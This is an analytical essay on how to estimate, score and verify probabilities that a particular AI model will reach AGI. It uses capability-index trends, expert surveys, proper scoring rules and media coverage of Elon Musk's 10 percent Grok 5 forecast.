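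In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. According to Epoch AI, the best score has since risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, estimated that the pace rose in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15, so the recent figure doesn't depend much on how the models are divided.

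### The threshold formula

Suppose a model counts as AGI if its ECI score reaches some threshold. The chance that it will is then

P = 1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)

- P is the probability that the model is AGI.
- T is the threshold, the lowest score that counts as AGI.
- μ is the score the forecaster expects the model to get.
- σ is the typical size of the error in that expectation (its standard deviation).
- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point.

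This example uses an expected score of 175 and an error of 4 points, both plausible for a record-setting model in the first half of 2027. Epoch's trend line reaches 170 on January 1, 2027, with a 90 percent prediction interval from 166 to 176. A bell curve with an interval that wide has a standard deviation (σ) of about 3 points, and the interval widens for later dates.

| Threshold T | (T − μ)/σ | Illustrative chance of AGI |
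|---|---|---|
| 170 | −1.25 | 89% |
| 175 | 0 | 50% |
| 180 | 1.25 | 11% |
| 185 | 2.5 | 0.6% |

Raising the threshold from 175 to 185 makes the chance about 80 times smaller, even though the forecaster's beliefs about the model stay the same. Those ten points equal less than nine months of progress at the current pace.

By this formula, a 10 percent chance with a σ of 4 puts the threshold about 5 points above the expected score. At 14 points a year, the trend covers those 5 points in a little over four months. So somebody who knows where the threshold is and gives the next record-setting model a 10 percent chance should give even odds to one released four or five months later. People who quote a figure like 10 percent may not intend to imply this.

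This method gives an odd result for Musk's claim. In October 2025 he expected Grok 5 by the end of the year, when Epoch's trend line stood at about 155.5. Epoch fitted that line later, so he couldn't have used it, but it shows where a typical record-setting model would have been. With a σ of 4, a 10 percent chance of AGI for such a model implies a threshold of about 160.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026, but Musk didn't call it AGI and hardly anyone else did. He may have expected Grok 5 to be far above the trend or been unsure what would count as AGI, but it seems most likely that he didn't calculate the number this way.

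The σ in these examples also leaves out the chance that the trend will change, because Epoch's interval covers only the uncertainty in the fitted line and the scatter of models around it. If the old trend for models without reasoning had continued, the best score in June 2026 would have been below 145. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month. An error of more than 17 points would be next to impossible with a σ of 4, but a change in method produced one in under two years. Ho and colleagues tested a longer trend by cutting it off in September 2024, which they chose as the worst moment for such a test because reasoning models were just appearing. The trend underestimated the following year only slightly, which is fairly encouraging for forecasts a year ahead but not much help in predicting how far the next change in method will move the line.

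### Which trend a model belongs to

Epoch's line runs through models that set a record on release. Thirteen models did so from September 2024 to June 2026. OpenAI made ten of them, Google DeepMind two, Anthropic one and xAI none.

| xAI model | Release | ECI score | Record trend at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.9 | 149.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | 152.1 | 157.6 |
| Grok 4.3 Beta | April 2026 | 149.2 | 159.9 |
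| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 153.9 | 163.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 156.2 | 164.4 |

xAI's score rose about 9 points in the 13 months between Grok 4 and Grok 4.6. At that pace, an xAI model released at the start of February 2027 would score about 160, while the record trend will be at about 171. With an illustrative threshold of 180 and a σ of 4, a model on the record trend has about a 1 percent chance of reaching it, and a model on xAI's trend has less than a one-in-a-million chance.

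Neither line is obviously right for Grok 5. Some of xAI's recent models were much smaller than Grok 4, which probably explains part of the gap, and Grok 5 should be larger than any of them. Musk presumably expects the extra size to make it score above both lines. That view would enter a calculation as a number, say 15 points above xAI's own trend.

### Nobody knows where the threshold is

No ECI score corresponds to AGI. Hong tested the two models with the highest ECI scores on real work, and both failed. This suggests that if AGI has to meet Epoch's standard for employees, the threshold is above the current record, but the test doesn't show how far above. One of the two models did better than the other despite their nearly equal ECI scores, so there may be no single score at which models start doing the job properly.

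*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, tried to place people on the scale. A single number doesn't work for this, because some tests that are hard for models are easy for people, and vice versa. A skilled generalist scores 22 percent, worse than guessing, on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, while the best model scores 95 percent. On puzzles such as ARC-AGI, most people score almost perfectly.

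The lab therefore gave every model and every group of people four scores. By the end of August 2026, models were ahead of all human groups in scientific knowledge and roughly level with a skilled generalist in work on long tasks. In abstract reasoning, they had probably passed the average person but were still behind experts. On that trend, they would pass domain experts in the spring of 2027 and top performers in mid-2028. The fourth score, for older question-answering tests, is uninformative because nobody has run those tests on current models.

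These dates are shaky because only 6 percent of the possible combinations of test and test-taker had a result, and the lab got two different answers when it ran its fit ten times. In four of the runs, the best models were still below the average person in abstract reasoning. But the approach does show that the threshold formula would have to cover several abilities at once. As another illustration, suppose AGI requires expert level on three abilities, and a model has chances of 90, 60 and 30 percent of reaching it on each. The chance of all three is 16 percent if they are independent and could be as high as 30 percent if they are positively correlated. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) similarly concludes from the history of intelligence testing that "human-level" is "neither a neutral target nor a single threshold".

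A forecaster can include doubt about the threshold in the calculation. Suppose the best guess for T is 200, with a standard deviation of 20. Combined with the standard deviation of 4 for the model's score, this gives a total of √(20² + 4²), or about 20.4. With an expected score of 175, the chance of AGI is then 1 − Φ(25/20.4), or 11 percent. A forecaster who is sure that the threshold is 180 also gets 11 percent, but expects the chance to reach 50 percent in four months, while the one who guesses 200 expects that to take almost two years.

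If the finished model scores exactly 175, the forecaster with a fixed threshold of 180 knows that it isn't AGI. The other still puts the chance at 11 percent, because nearly all of that forecaster's doubt was about where the threshold lies, and the score doesn't reduce that doubt.

Doubt about which *definition* applies works as a weighted average. Suppose a lenient definition puts the threshold at 175, a middling one at 180 and a strict one at 185, and the forecaster thinks that the eventual judge will use them with chances of 20, 50 and 30 percent. The overall figure is

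0.2 × 50% + 0.5 × 11% + 0.3 × 0.6% ≈ 15%.

The lenient definition has a fifth of the weight but contributes about two thirds of the total. If the forecaster moves ten percentage points of weight from the lenient definition to the strict one, the total falls to about 10 or 11 percent. A developer who says that a model's chances are "rising" could therefore have learned something about the model, or could have only given more weight to an easier definition.

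This average of 15 percent is the probability of an event only if somebody will choose a definition. If nobody will, the forecaster would do better to publish the three figures separately.

### From a date to a model

The second method starts from a date forecast. Suppose AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within three years, and that six equally promising models are due in that time. Let p be the chance that a model is AGI if none before it was. The chance that all six fall short is (1 − p)^6, which has to equal 50 percent. This gives p = 1 − 0.5^(1/6), or about 11 percent. With 36 models instead of six, p is about 2 percent. Both figures are illustrative, and both need four assumptions:

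- AGI will arrive as one of the models counted, not through some other system.
- The forecaster knows how many models there will be.
- All of them are equally promising.
- The failure of one says nothing about the others.

Deciding how many models to count takes some judgment. At the recent rate of 13 record-setting models in 21 months, about 22 would appear in three years, and each would have about a 3 percent chance of reaching AGI. But Epoch lists GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, released two months apart, as separate records. Treating them as one model would lower the count and raise the chance for each.

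Models are not equally promising either. GPT-5 Pro improved on GPT-5 by 0.3 points, while o1 had beaten the previous record by 6. A better version of the method spreads the 50 percent over points on the index instead of over models. At 14 points a year, the record would rise 42 points in three years. If each new point has the same chance of reaching AGI, given that no earlier point has, a model that adds 6 points has a chance of about 9 percent and one that adds 0.3 points has a chance of about 0.5 percent. A model that doesn't beat the record has no chance by this method. Grok 4.6 was 6 points below the record when xAI released it, so Grok 5 would have to make up that gap before it had any chance of being the first AGI.

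The assumption of independence is the weakest. Developers use similar methods, chips and data, so if current methods can't produce AGI, all six models will probably fail. In one extreme case, there is a 50 percent chance that current methods are good enough, and the first model will succeed if they are. That model then has a 50 percent chance, not 11 percent. In another, the methods have the same chance of being good enough, but only the sixth model will be big enough, so the first has no chance. The date forecast is the same in both cases, so it sets a maximum for any one model's chance but does very little to narrow it further.

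The 11 percent is the chance that a model will be AGI if all its predecessors fell short, not the chance that any given model in the series will be AGI. If developers keep what they have learned, every model after the first AGI will also be AGI, so the sixth model's chance, seen from today, is the full 50 percent. The chance that Grok 5 will be AGI is therefore different from the chance that it will be the first AGI, and the former goes up if xAI releases it late.

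### Asking experts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the largest regular survey of expert opinion on AI, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In April and May 2026, the institute asked panelists about AGI. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives one of the most careful definitions so far. A commercially available system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The system is compared with how people performed in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as workers start using AI.

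The panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. This settles who decides, but it makes the estimate a forecast of the panel's opinion rather than of the system's existence. The median expert put the chance at 80 percent. Assuming the panel does come to agree, the median expert expects this to happen in 2050, with a 25 percent chance that it happens by 2039.

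Multiplying the two figures gives a chance of about 20 percent by 2039, although combining medians this way is crude. If record-setting models keep appearing at the present rate, there will be about 100 by the end of 2039, each with a chance of roughly 0.2 percent. That illustrative figure is a fiftieth of Musk's 10 percent. The definitions differ, and Musk's is probably easier to meet, but the LEAP experts also expect much slower progress than company leaders do.

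Small differences in wording can change what such a survey measures. A footnote in the same post describes the AGI question as about "top human performance", a higher standard than the 90th percentile in the main text. The panel's first round, in 2025, had a more serious problem. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would later say that each description fitted best. The institute then reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23 percent, as the chance that it would happen.

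The share of a panel that picks an outcome is different from the probability of that outcome. An expert who is certain that 23 percent of the panel will pick "rapid" and the rest something slower would answer 23, and so would one who sees a 23 percent chance that everybody will pick "rapid". The first expert thinks rapid progress has almost no chance of being the panel's verdict. After critics pointed out the mistake, the Forecasting Research Institute revised the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. Professional survey designers confused a share of people with a probability, so a chief executive answering a question on a podcast could do so too.

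Someone then has to combine the answers. Suppose five experts give a model chances of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 60 percent. The median is 5 percent and the mean is about 16 percent. Converting the answers to odds, taking their geometric mean and converting back gives about 7 percent. The median ignores how extreme the fifth answer is, which is sensible if the expert misread the question but a mistake if they have seen the model. If a survey publishes only one summary figure, readers can't see how much the choice of method affected it.

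A single figure for a group of experts also hides how much they disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. When the reported figure is 10 percent, a particular expert may well have said 2 or 40 percent.

The record on accuracy is mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared 2022 forecasts by domain experts and superforecasters on 38 questions that had come due by mid-2025, and found that the two groups did about equally well. The questions covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, so the result doesn't conflict with Todd's finding that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than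 AI experts did.

A LEAP forecast from 2026 fits Todd's finding. Panelists predicted the length of the longest software task that a model would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The figure stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR credited Anthropic's Mythos Preview with 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the progress that experts had expected in eight months appeared in less than three weeks. But Anthropic had described the model in April, and some panelists may not have allowed for a system that METR hadn't finished testing.

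Over nine months, experts who answered both times also raised their expectation of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. This is a reason to think the panel's AGI dates are too late. It doesn't show that a 10 percent chance for one model is right, because the dates could be off by a decade and any given model could still have a chance of well under 1 percent of reaching AGI.

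None of these LEAP questions was about a named model. Anthropic's staff surveys come closer, but they are about one junior job.

### What a developer can see before training ends

Unlike any panel, the developers of an unfinished model know how much computation and data its training will use. They can also test early versions of it, and train a series of small models in the same way and extrapolate the results to full size. They may have better measuring tools as well. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on one of Anthropic's model cards, Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI with hundreds of tests, most of them private, and its scores are not comparable with the public ones.

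*From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that extrapolations have worked for much larger models of the same family but have failed in other settings. Results from Ho and colleagues show why the family matters. Within each generation of Meta's LLaMA models, capability rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation used in training, but the slope was 0.18 for the first generation, 0.20 for the second and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1. Converted roughly to ECI points, ten times the computation added about 11 points in the second generation and under 7 in LLaMA 3.1. Using the second-generation slope to predict LLaMA 3.1's gain would have overestimated it by about 4 points, as much as the whole error σ in the examples above. Ho and colleagues could not explain why the slopes differed.

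Early test results can mislead too, especially on tests that the model has nearly mastered. *A Benchmark Is a Sensor* works through a simplified case in which someone learns one test score for a new model. If the score is in the range where the test still separates models well, the estimated ECI is 161.6, give or take 0.75. If the score is 95 percent, which is close to the test's ceiling, the estimate is 176, give or take 4, so a developer learns that the model is very good but not much about how good.

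Inside knowledge can still improve a forecast a lot if the threshold is clear. The illustrative model has an expected score of 175 and a threshold of 180. If early results confirm the 175 and halve the error to 2 points, the chance of AGI falls from 11 percent to 0.6 percent. If they raise the expected score to 178 with the same smaller error, the chance rises to 16 percent. But for a forecaster who thinks the threshold is around 200, give or take 20, the second result raises the chance only from 11 to 14 percent. Without a clear definition of AGI, engineers who know a model thoroughly can still be little better than outsiders at estimating its probability of reaching AGI.

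Developers can estimate the chance much better than outsiders when they have found a new method that outsiders don't know about. In the summer of 2024, an outsider projecting the old trend could not have foreseen reasoning models, which OpenAI was already building. A sudden jump in a developer's stated probability might reflect such a method, but there is little sign that Musk's estimate did. He gave his 10 percent early in training, and xAI has since changed its plans for the model so much that any early results he had seen by then arguably came from a different model family.

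## Why one probability is hard to check

Even if everyone eventually agrees on whether Grok 5 is AGI, the answer won't refute Musk's 10 percent estimate. If it isn't AGI, he can point out that he gave that outcome a 90 percent chance. If it is, he can point out that he took the possibility seriously more than a year in advance. In the same way, one rainy day doesn't refute a 10 percent forecast of rain. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0 or 100 percent, and it is weak evidence for or against any other figure.

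### Scores for a single forecast

Forecasters usually grade a probability with the Brier score or the logarithmic score. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A perfect forecast scores zero on both. Worse forecasts have higher Brier scores and more negative logarithmic scores.

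| Stated chance of AGI | Brier score if AGI | Brier score if not | Logarithmic score if AGI | Logarithmic score if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 | −3.91 | −0.02 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | minus infinity | 0 |

If Grok 5 is not AGI, Musk's Brier score will be 0.01, close to the perfect score of 0. But someone who ruled out AGI without thinking about it would score 0.

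Both scores reward honesty on average. Someone who believes the chance is 10 percent expects a Brier score of 0.09 from saying so, 0.096 from saying 2 percent and 0.10 from saying zero. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains that statisticians call a score with this property "proper". The Brier score would lose this property without the squaring. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the absolute difference between forecast and outcome as an example of an improper score. With that score, the same person would expect an error of 0.18 from saying 10 percent but only 0.10 from saying zero, so they would do better by lying.

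The logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence much more heavily. MacKay says that a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens is like a gambler who has bet everything on the wrong result. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests that this heavier penalty may suit alarm systems, where overconfidence can put lives at risk.

### Thirty-six failures

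A forecaster's score is more informative when compared with another forecaster's. Suppose an optimist gives each new model a 10 percent chance of being AGI and a skeptic gives each one 2 percent. The optimist then gives each model a 90 percent chance of falling short, and the skeptic 98 percent. When a model does fall short, the evidence favors the skeptic only slightly, by a ratio of 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09 to 1.

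If the models are independent, these ratios multiply. Somebody who starts out trusting both forecasters equally, and wants odds of 20 to 1 that the skeptic is right, needs n failures in a row, where

(0.98/0.90)^n ≥ 20.

Suppose an optimist gives each new record-setting model a 10% chance of being AGI, and a skeptic gives it 2%. It would take 36 failures in a row to favor the skeptic's estimate by 20 to 1. At the recent pace of 13 record-setting models in 21 months, that would take almost five years. Even if the skeptic is right, there is a slightly better than even chance that at least one of those 36 models will be AGI. A single success would favor the optimist's estimate by 5 to 1, canceling out about 19 failures.

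The calculation also assumes that both forecasters repeat the same figure for five years. A sensible forecaster would change the figure as models improved, and Musk has given a percentage for only one model.

US presidential elections pose a similar problem because they happen only every four years, although people agree on who won most of them. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculated that a forecaster who calls 75 percent of elections correctly would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95 percent chance of a better record than a coin flip. It would take 2,588 years to distinguish a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives the eventual favorite 89 percent from a rival who gives 85 percent.

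### Why one developer's models are not independent trials

Models from the same developer share methods, data and engineers, so they tend to fail for the same reasons. In the extreme case, the optimist thinks there is a 10 percent chance that xAI's approach works and all its models from now on will be AGI, and a 90 percent chance that none will be. The skeptic puts these chances at 2 and 98 percent. After the first failure, both are certain that the rest will fail too, so the other 35 failures add no evidence and the odds stay at 1.09 to 1.

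Real cases lie somewhere between this and full independence. Grimmer and colleagues give a formula for the states in a presidential election, where a polling error in one state often turns up in others. Rearranged, it implies that N results with a correlation of ρ between every pair are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent results. With a correlation of 0.2, 36 models are worth 4.5 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth fewer than two, and so are a thousand models.

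Nobody has measured this correlation for reaching AGI, but the models' mistakes suggest that it isn't small. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of many models on the same questions. Models agreed more often when they had the same developer, a similar size or the same basic architecture. Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97 percent of the questions that both got wrong. For a Google model and one from the company Writer, the figure was more than 99 percent, so using models from different developers doesn't guarantee independence either. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, which makes it harder to learn from a series of leading models.

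### What "10% and rising" can mean

Musk's "and rising" can describe how his estimate had changed, but as a prediction it seems to break the rule that an estimate should already include whatever the forecaster expects to learn. This is because a rational forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. Mathematicians call this the martingale property, and it follows from the rules of probability no matter what the forecaster is about to learn.

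A forecaster can still expect that the estimate will *probably* rise. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives the example of a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. Every day without a gaffe improves his chances a little, and a gaffe reduces them to zero. Similarly, a forecaster who gives Grok 5 a 10 percent chance of reaching AGI could be 91 percent sure of raising that estimate to 11 percent next month, if the other 9 percent was the chance of a disaster that would rule out AGI. The average of the possible estimates is still about 10 percent. If Musk meant this, "and rising" left out the possible disaster.

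Augenblick and Rabin also derive a test that doesn't require knowing what the right estimate would have been. It adds up the squares of the changes in a forecaster's estimate until the outcome is known. For a rational forecaster who starts at p, this total should average p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for a forecast of 10 percent. Forecasters who keep making large changes to their estimates without becoming more certain will exceed it.

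They applied this idea to 3,408 people who had forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' estimates moved 20 percent more than their growing certainty justified. Prices on Betfair, a betting exchange, moved only about 5 percent too much across more than 286,000 sporting events. So individual forecasters clearly break the rule, but mostly by swinging back and forth. The test is poor at detecting a steady drift in one direction, which is what "and rising" suggests.

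Suppose Musk's "will be AGI" post expressed a belief of 90 percent. His estimate then went from 10 percent to 90 and back to about 10 within a month or so. The squared changes add up to 0.8² + 0.8², or 1.28, about 14 times the expected 0.09. A rational forecaster would reach a total that high at most 7 percent of the time, which is a further reason to read "will be AGI" as promotion.

It is much harder to show that a forecaster is irrational when their estimate creeps from 10 to 11 to 12 percent. Augenblick and Rabin prove that very small total movement in a single series of forecasts can't show irrationality, because a rational forecaster could produce the same series. For example, a rational estimate of a politician's chance of winning could rise slightly each day the politician avoids a gaffe.

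### When nobody can settle the claim

Scores and tests of rationality all need an outcome, and claims that a model will be AGI often don't have one. Old technology forecasts had the same problem. In 1964, forecasters predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. "Wide access" is no vaguer than "AGI", but Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that the growth of the internet makes the prediction true in different decades, depending on whether the phrase means thousands, millions or billions of users.

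Written criteria help, but they don't always work. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), AI systems wrote 1,499 forecasting questions and later resolved them. An expert who checked 100 of the results found two wrong answers and two questions that the systems should have declared void. An error rate of a few percent is good, but it matters when one forecaster gives a model a 10 percent chance of reaching AGI and another gives it 2 percent. If judges have a 5 percent chance of mistaking an ordinary model for AGI, a verdict of "AGI" favors the higher estimate by only about 2 to 1, compared with 5 to 1 if they never made that mistake.

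Claims without deadlines distort a forecaster's record. Suppose someone makes 20 such claims at 10 percent each, and two come true. The other 18 have not failed, because they might still come true. Anyone who counts only the settled claims will find that both came true and conclude that the forecaster was far too cautious.

xAI can change what it builds and what it names the result, so it isn't even certain which model will be Grok 5. xAI also holds most of the evidence. Once it releases Grok 5, outsiders will be able to test the model, and a single failure could show that it falls short of Musk's definition. Showing that it is AGI would take far more tests, and xAI can choose which of its own results to publish.

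Musk made the forecast, his company builds the model, and he is also likely to be among the first to announce whether the forecast has come true. Suppose xAI would certainly announce AGI if Grok 5 were AGI, and would have a 50 percent chance of announcing it otherwise. The optimist would then put the probability of an announcement at 55 percent (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5) and the skeptic at 51 percent (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5). An announcement would favor the optimist by 1.08 to 1, about as little as one failure favors the skeptic.

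OpenAI also judged its own success when it said it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. Such judgments can be honest, but their value as evidence depends on how likely the company would have been to say the same thing if it had failed.

### A record of smaller forecasts

Because there are so few cases, one option is to grade forecasters on questions that come up more often and have clearer answers. If Musk had accurately predicted the release dates, sizes and test scores of Grok models, his 10 percent estimate for AGI would deserve more attention.

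Forecasts are also easier to check when they predict more than a yes or no. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes this argument against Grimmer and colleagues in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024). Election forecasters predict the margin of victory as well as the winner, and the margin contains much more information. Gelman thinks this makes it easy to show that good forecasts beat coin flips, although he agrees that there will never be enough elections to rank the reasonable forecasts.

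Test scores can serve as the margins for AI models. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, extending xAI's own trend gives a score of about 160 for a model released in early February 2027, while extending the trend for record-setting models gives about 171. Suppose one forecaster expects Grok 5 to follow xAI's trend and another expects it to match the record trend, both with a standard deviation of 4 points. If Grok 5 scores 170, that result favors the second forecaster by about 22 to 1, which is as much evidence as 36 failures to reach AGI would provide. The score would show which forecaster had the better idea of xAI's progress, but not where the threshold for AGI lies.

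Luck still matters in a short record. MacKay won his mathematics department's prediction tournament for the 2010 soccer World Cup, which had 64 matches. His average Brier score was only 0.002 better than the runner-up's, who had copied the bookmakers' odds, and he concludes that he was probably lucky. He estimates that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by about 10 percentage points, their average scores over 100 questions must differ by more than 0.02 before the difference suggests skill.

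Somebody other than the forecaster should also choose the questions. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) warns that people can improve their Brier scores by choosing easy questions, and corrects for this by comparing each score with other people's scores on the same question. According to Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *Comparative testing of experts*, comparison can also identify which of two experts is informed, whereas a strategic forecaster who knows nothing can pass any test taken alone.

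The forecaster's record would need enough forecasts near 10 percent, because someone can be good at judging likely events and bad at judging unlikely ones. Fifty such forecasts would be a useful start. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about five of the 50 events should happen, and there is only a 3 percent chance that fewer than two will. The questions should cover several developers, because otherwise one failed training run could decide many of them at once. The forecaster would also have to publish every forecast in advance.

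Grimmer and colleagues doubt that skill at forecasting sports or congressional races carries over to presidential elections, and skill at forecasting AI models' test scores may likewise not carry over to AGI. Someone who predicts test scores well has shown that they understand how fast models improve, which is necessary but not sufficient for estimating the chance of AGI. A good record on smaller questions is still much better evidence than no record.

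### A Grok 5 claim that outsiders could check

Musk could replace his original post with something like this:

> There is a 10 percent chance that xAI will release a model called Grok 5 to paying customers by June 30, 2027, and that the version sold on the first day will complete at least 270 of 300 test tasks, including at least six of the ten tasks from each of 30 occupations. An outside testing organization will choose the tasks before the release and publish the result by December 31, 2027.

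The claim also needs rules. Each task would be work that people do at a computer and that takes an experienced worker between an hour and a week. The organization would have no financial stake in xAI or its competitors. It would publish its grading rules in advance and keep the tasks secret. People who do these jobs would grade the results without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them, and would count a task as complete if they would accept the work from a colleague. Grok 5 could use any tools that come with the product, but xAI's staff could not help it.

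Taken literally, Musk's definition would require Grok 5 to complete all 300 tasks. The pass mark is lower because people also fail at tasks and graders make mistakes. A model that could do 95 percent of such work would almost certainly pass, while one that could do 85 percent would have about a 1 percent chance. Requiring at least six out of ten tasks in every occupation would prevent a model that excels at programming but can't do bookkeeping from passing.

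If xAI hasn't released Grok 5 by the end of June, the claim has failed. This removes any benefit from holding back the name, but it also lowers the probability Musk should state. If he thinks there is an 80 percent chance of a release by then, and a 10 percent chance that the released model would pass, he should say 8 percent instead of 10. xAI would also have to keep the first-day version available until testing was over, which Musk can promise but an outside forecaster couldn't. If xAI didn't do so, the claim would fail.

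He should also predict the number of tasks Grok 5 will complete. Leaving aside the release date and the minimum for each occupation, someone who expects 232, with a standard deviation of 30, gives a 10 percent chance of reaching 270. Someone who expects 208, with the same standard deviation, gives 2 percent. If Grok 5 completes 230 tasks, it fails the test, and the failure alone slightly supports the 2 percent forecast. But a count of 230 is 1.3 times as likely under the 10 percent forecast. If Grok 5 completes only 150, that count is more than 6 times as likely under the 2 percent forecast.

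## How the figures are announced, reported and regulated

Most people who heard about Musk's 10 percent estimate saw a one-sentence post or an article about it, without any of the conditions needed to check the claim. Several of the articles also changed what the number meant.

### Five reports of one post

LatestLY's *Elon Musk on Grok 5* quotes the post exactly, but also attributes to Musk the claim that Grok 5 "shows early signs" of potentially achieving AGI. The post mentions no signs, and training had begun only the month before. The site rated its own article five out of five for trustworthiness because it had checked Musk's official account, which confirms that he posted the number but can't show whether the estimate is reliable.

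AppleMagazine's *Elon Musk Bets on Grok 5* put the most emphasis on the likelihood that the model would not reach AGI, describing the odds as low and the chance as "only" one in ten. But it quotes Musk as saying that the model "has about a ten percent chance", which is not the wording of the October 18 post. It also concludes that "xAI sees Grok 5 as more than an incremental update", although Musk had written "my estimate", not the company's. A company estimate would suggest that engineers had worked on the figure, and there is no public evidence that they had.

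Geeky Gadgets, summarizing a video by the channel TheAIGRID, described Musk's assertion as "backed by a growing 10% probability of success", as if the number were evidence for the claim rather than the claim itself. The article also says Musk envisions AGI as matching or surpassing a well-educated adult. That is very close to the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, not to Musk's own, so readers would have applied his 10 percent to the wrong definition.

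TweetDelete's *Elon Musk Estimates 10% Probability That Grok 5 Could Become AGI* (2025), a blog post by a company that sells a tool for deleting posts, made Musk sound more careful than he was. It said he presented the figure as a "rough, public-facing gauge" rather than a formal guarantee, but Musk's post contains no such caveat. TeslaMagz quoted the 10 percent correctly but then wrote that he "added" that Grok 5 would be AGI or something indistinguishable from it, as if the second statement built on the first.

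LatestLY, AppleMagazine and Geeky Gadgets all explained what AGI means, but none used Musk's definition or wrote that he gave Grok 5 a 90 percent chance of falling short. These are small outlets and can't represent the press as a whole. Still, their mistakes go in different directions, which suggests that the writers were filling gaps in the post more than promoting Musk. An article needs a definition and reasons, and the post gave neither.

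### What people hear in a probability

Even an accurately quoted percentage can mislead, because people often don't know what it is a percentage of. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what that forecast means. They could answer that it would rain for 30 percent of the day, in 30 percent of the region, or on 30 percent of days like tomorrow. The last answer is correct, but a majority chose it only in New York. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, more people chose the first.

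Readers can make a similar mistake with "10 percent AGI" by taking it to mean that Grok 5 will have a tenth of AGI's abilities. No experiment seems to have tested whether readers do this, but people have had much more practice with rain forecasts than with AGI forecasts.

Stating a probability in words creates a different and worse problem, because people can agree on a phrase while meaning different odds by it. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, described in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) how his office had once called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their figures ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

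Publishing definitions of such terms has limited effect. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90 percent. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, Budescu and colleagues (2014) gave people in 24 countries sentences from the panel's reports. Readers generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Other participants, who saw the numerical range beside the term in each sentence, gave interpretations closer to the official meaning.

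Apart from the probability it conveys, a phrase can also influence decisions by emphasising either that something might happen or that it might not. Teigen and Brun (1999), in *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*, asked people whether a patient should try a new treatment. About nine in ten recommended it when there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only about a third did when its helpfulness was "quite uncertain", although people understood the two phrases to mean roughly the same probability. Among those given a number instead, the share who recommended it was in between.

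A journalist can report Musk's post as "Grok 5 has a 10 percent chance of achieving AGI" or as "Grok 5 will probably not be AGI." The first headline makes people think about success and the second about failure. Musk's phrase "and rising" makes them think about success even more.

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, tested how people judge advisers who express uncertainty. Across 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure" but did not penalize those who gave a numerical probability. When they had to choose, they tended to prefer an adviser who expressed uncertainty about the event to one who claimed certainty.

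So a speaker can sound both confident and honest by saying "10 percent", but loses credibility by saying "I don't know". Developers therefore have a reason to state a number even when "I don't know" would be more accurate. The participants judged ordinary forecasts, though, and people may be more suspicious of a chief executive talking about his own product.

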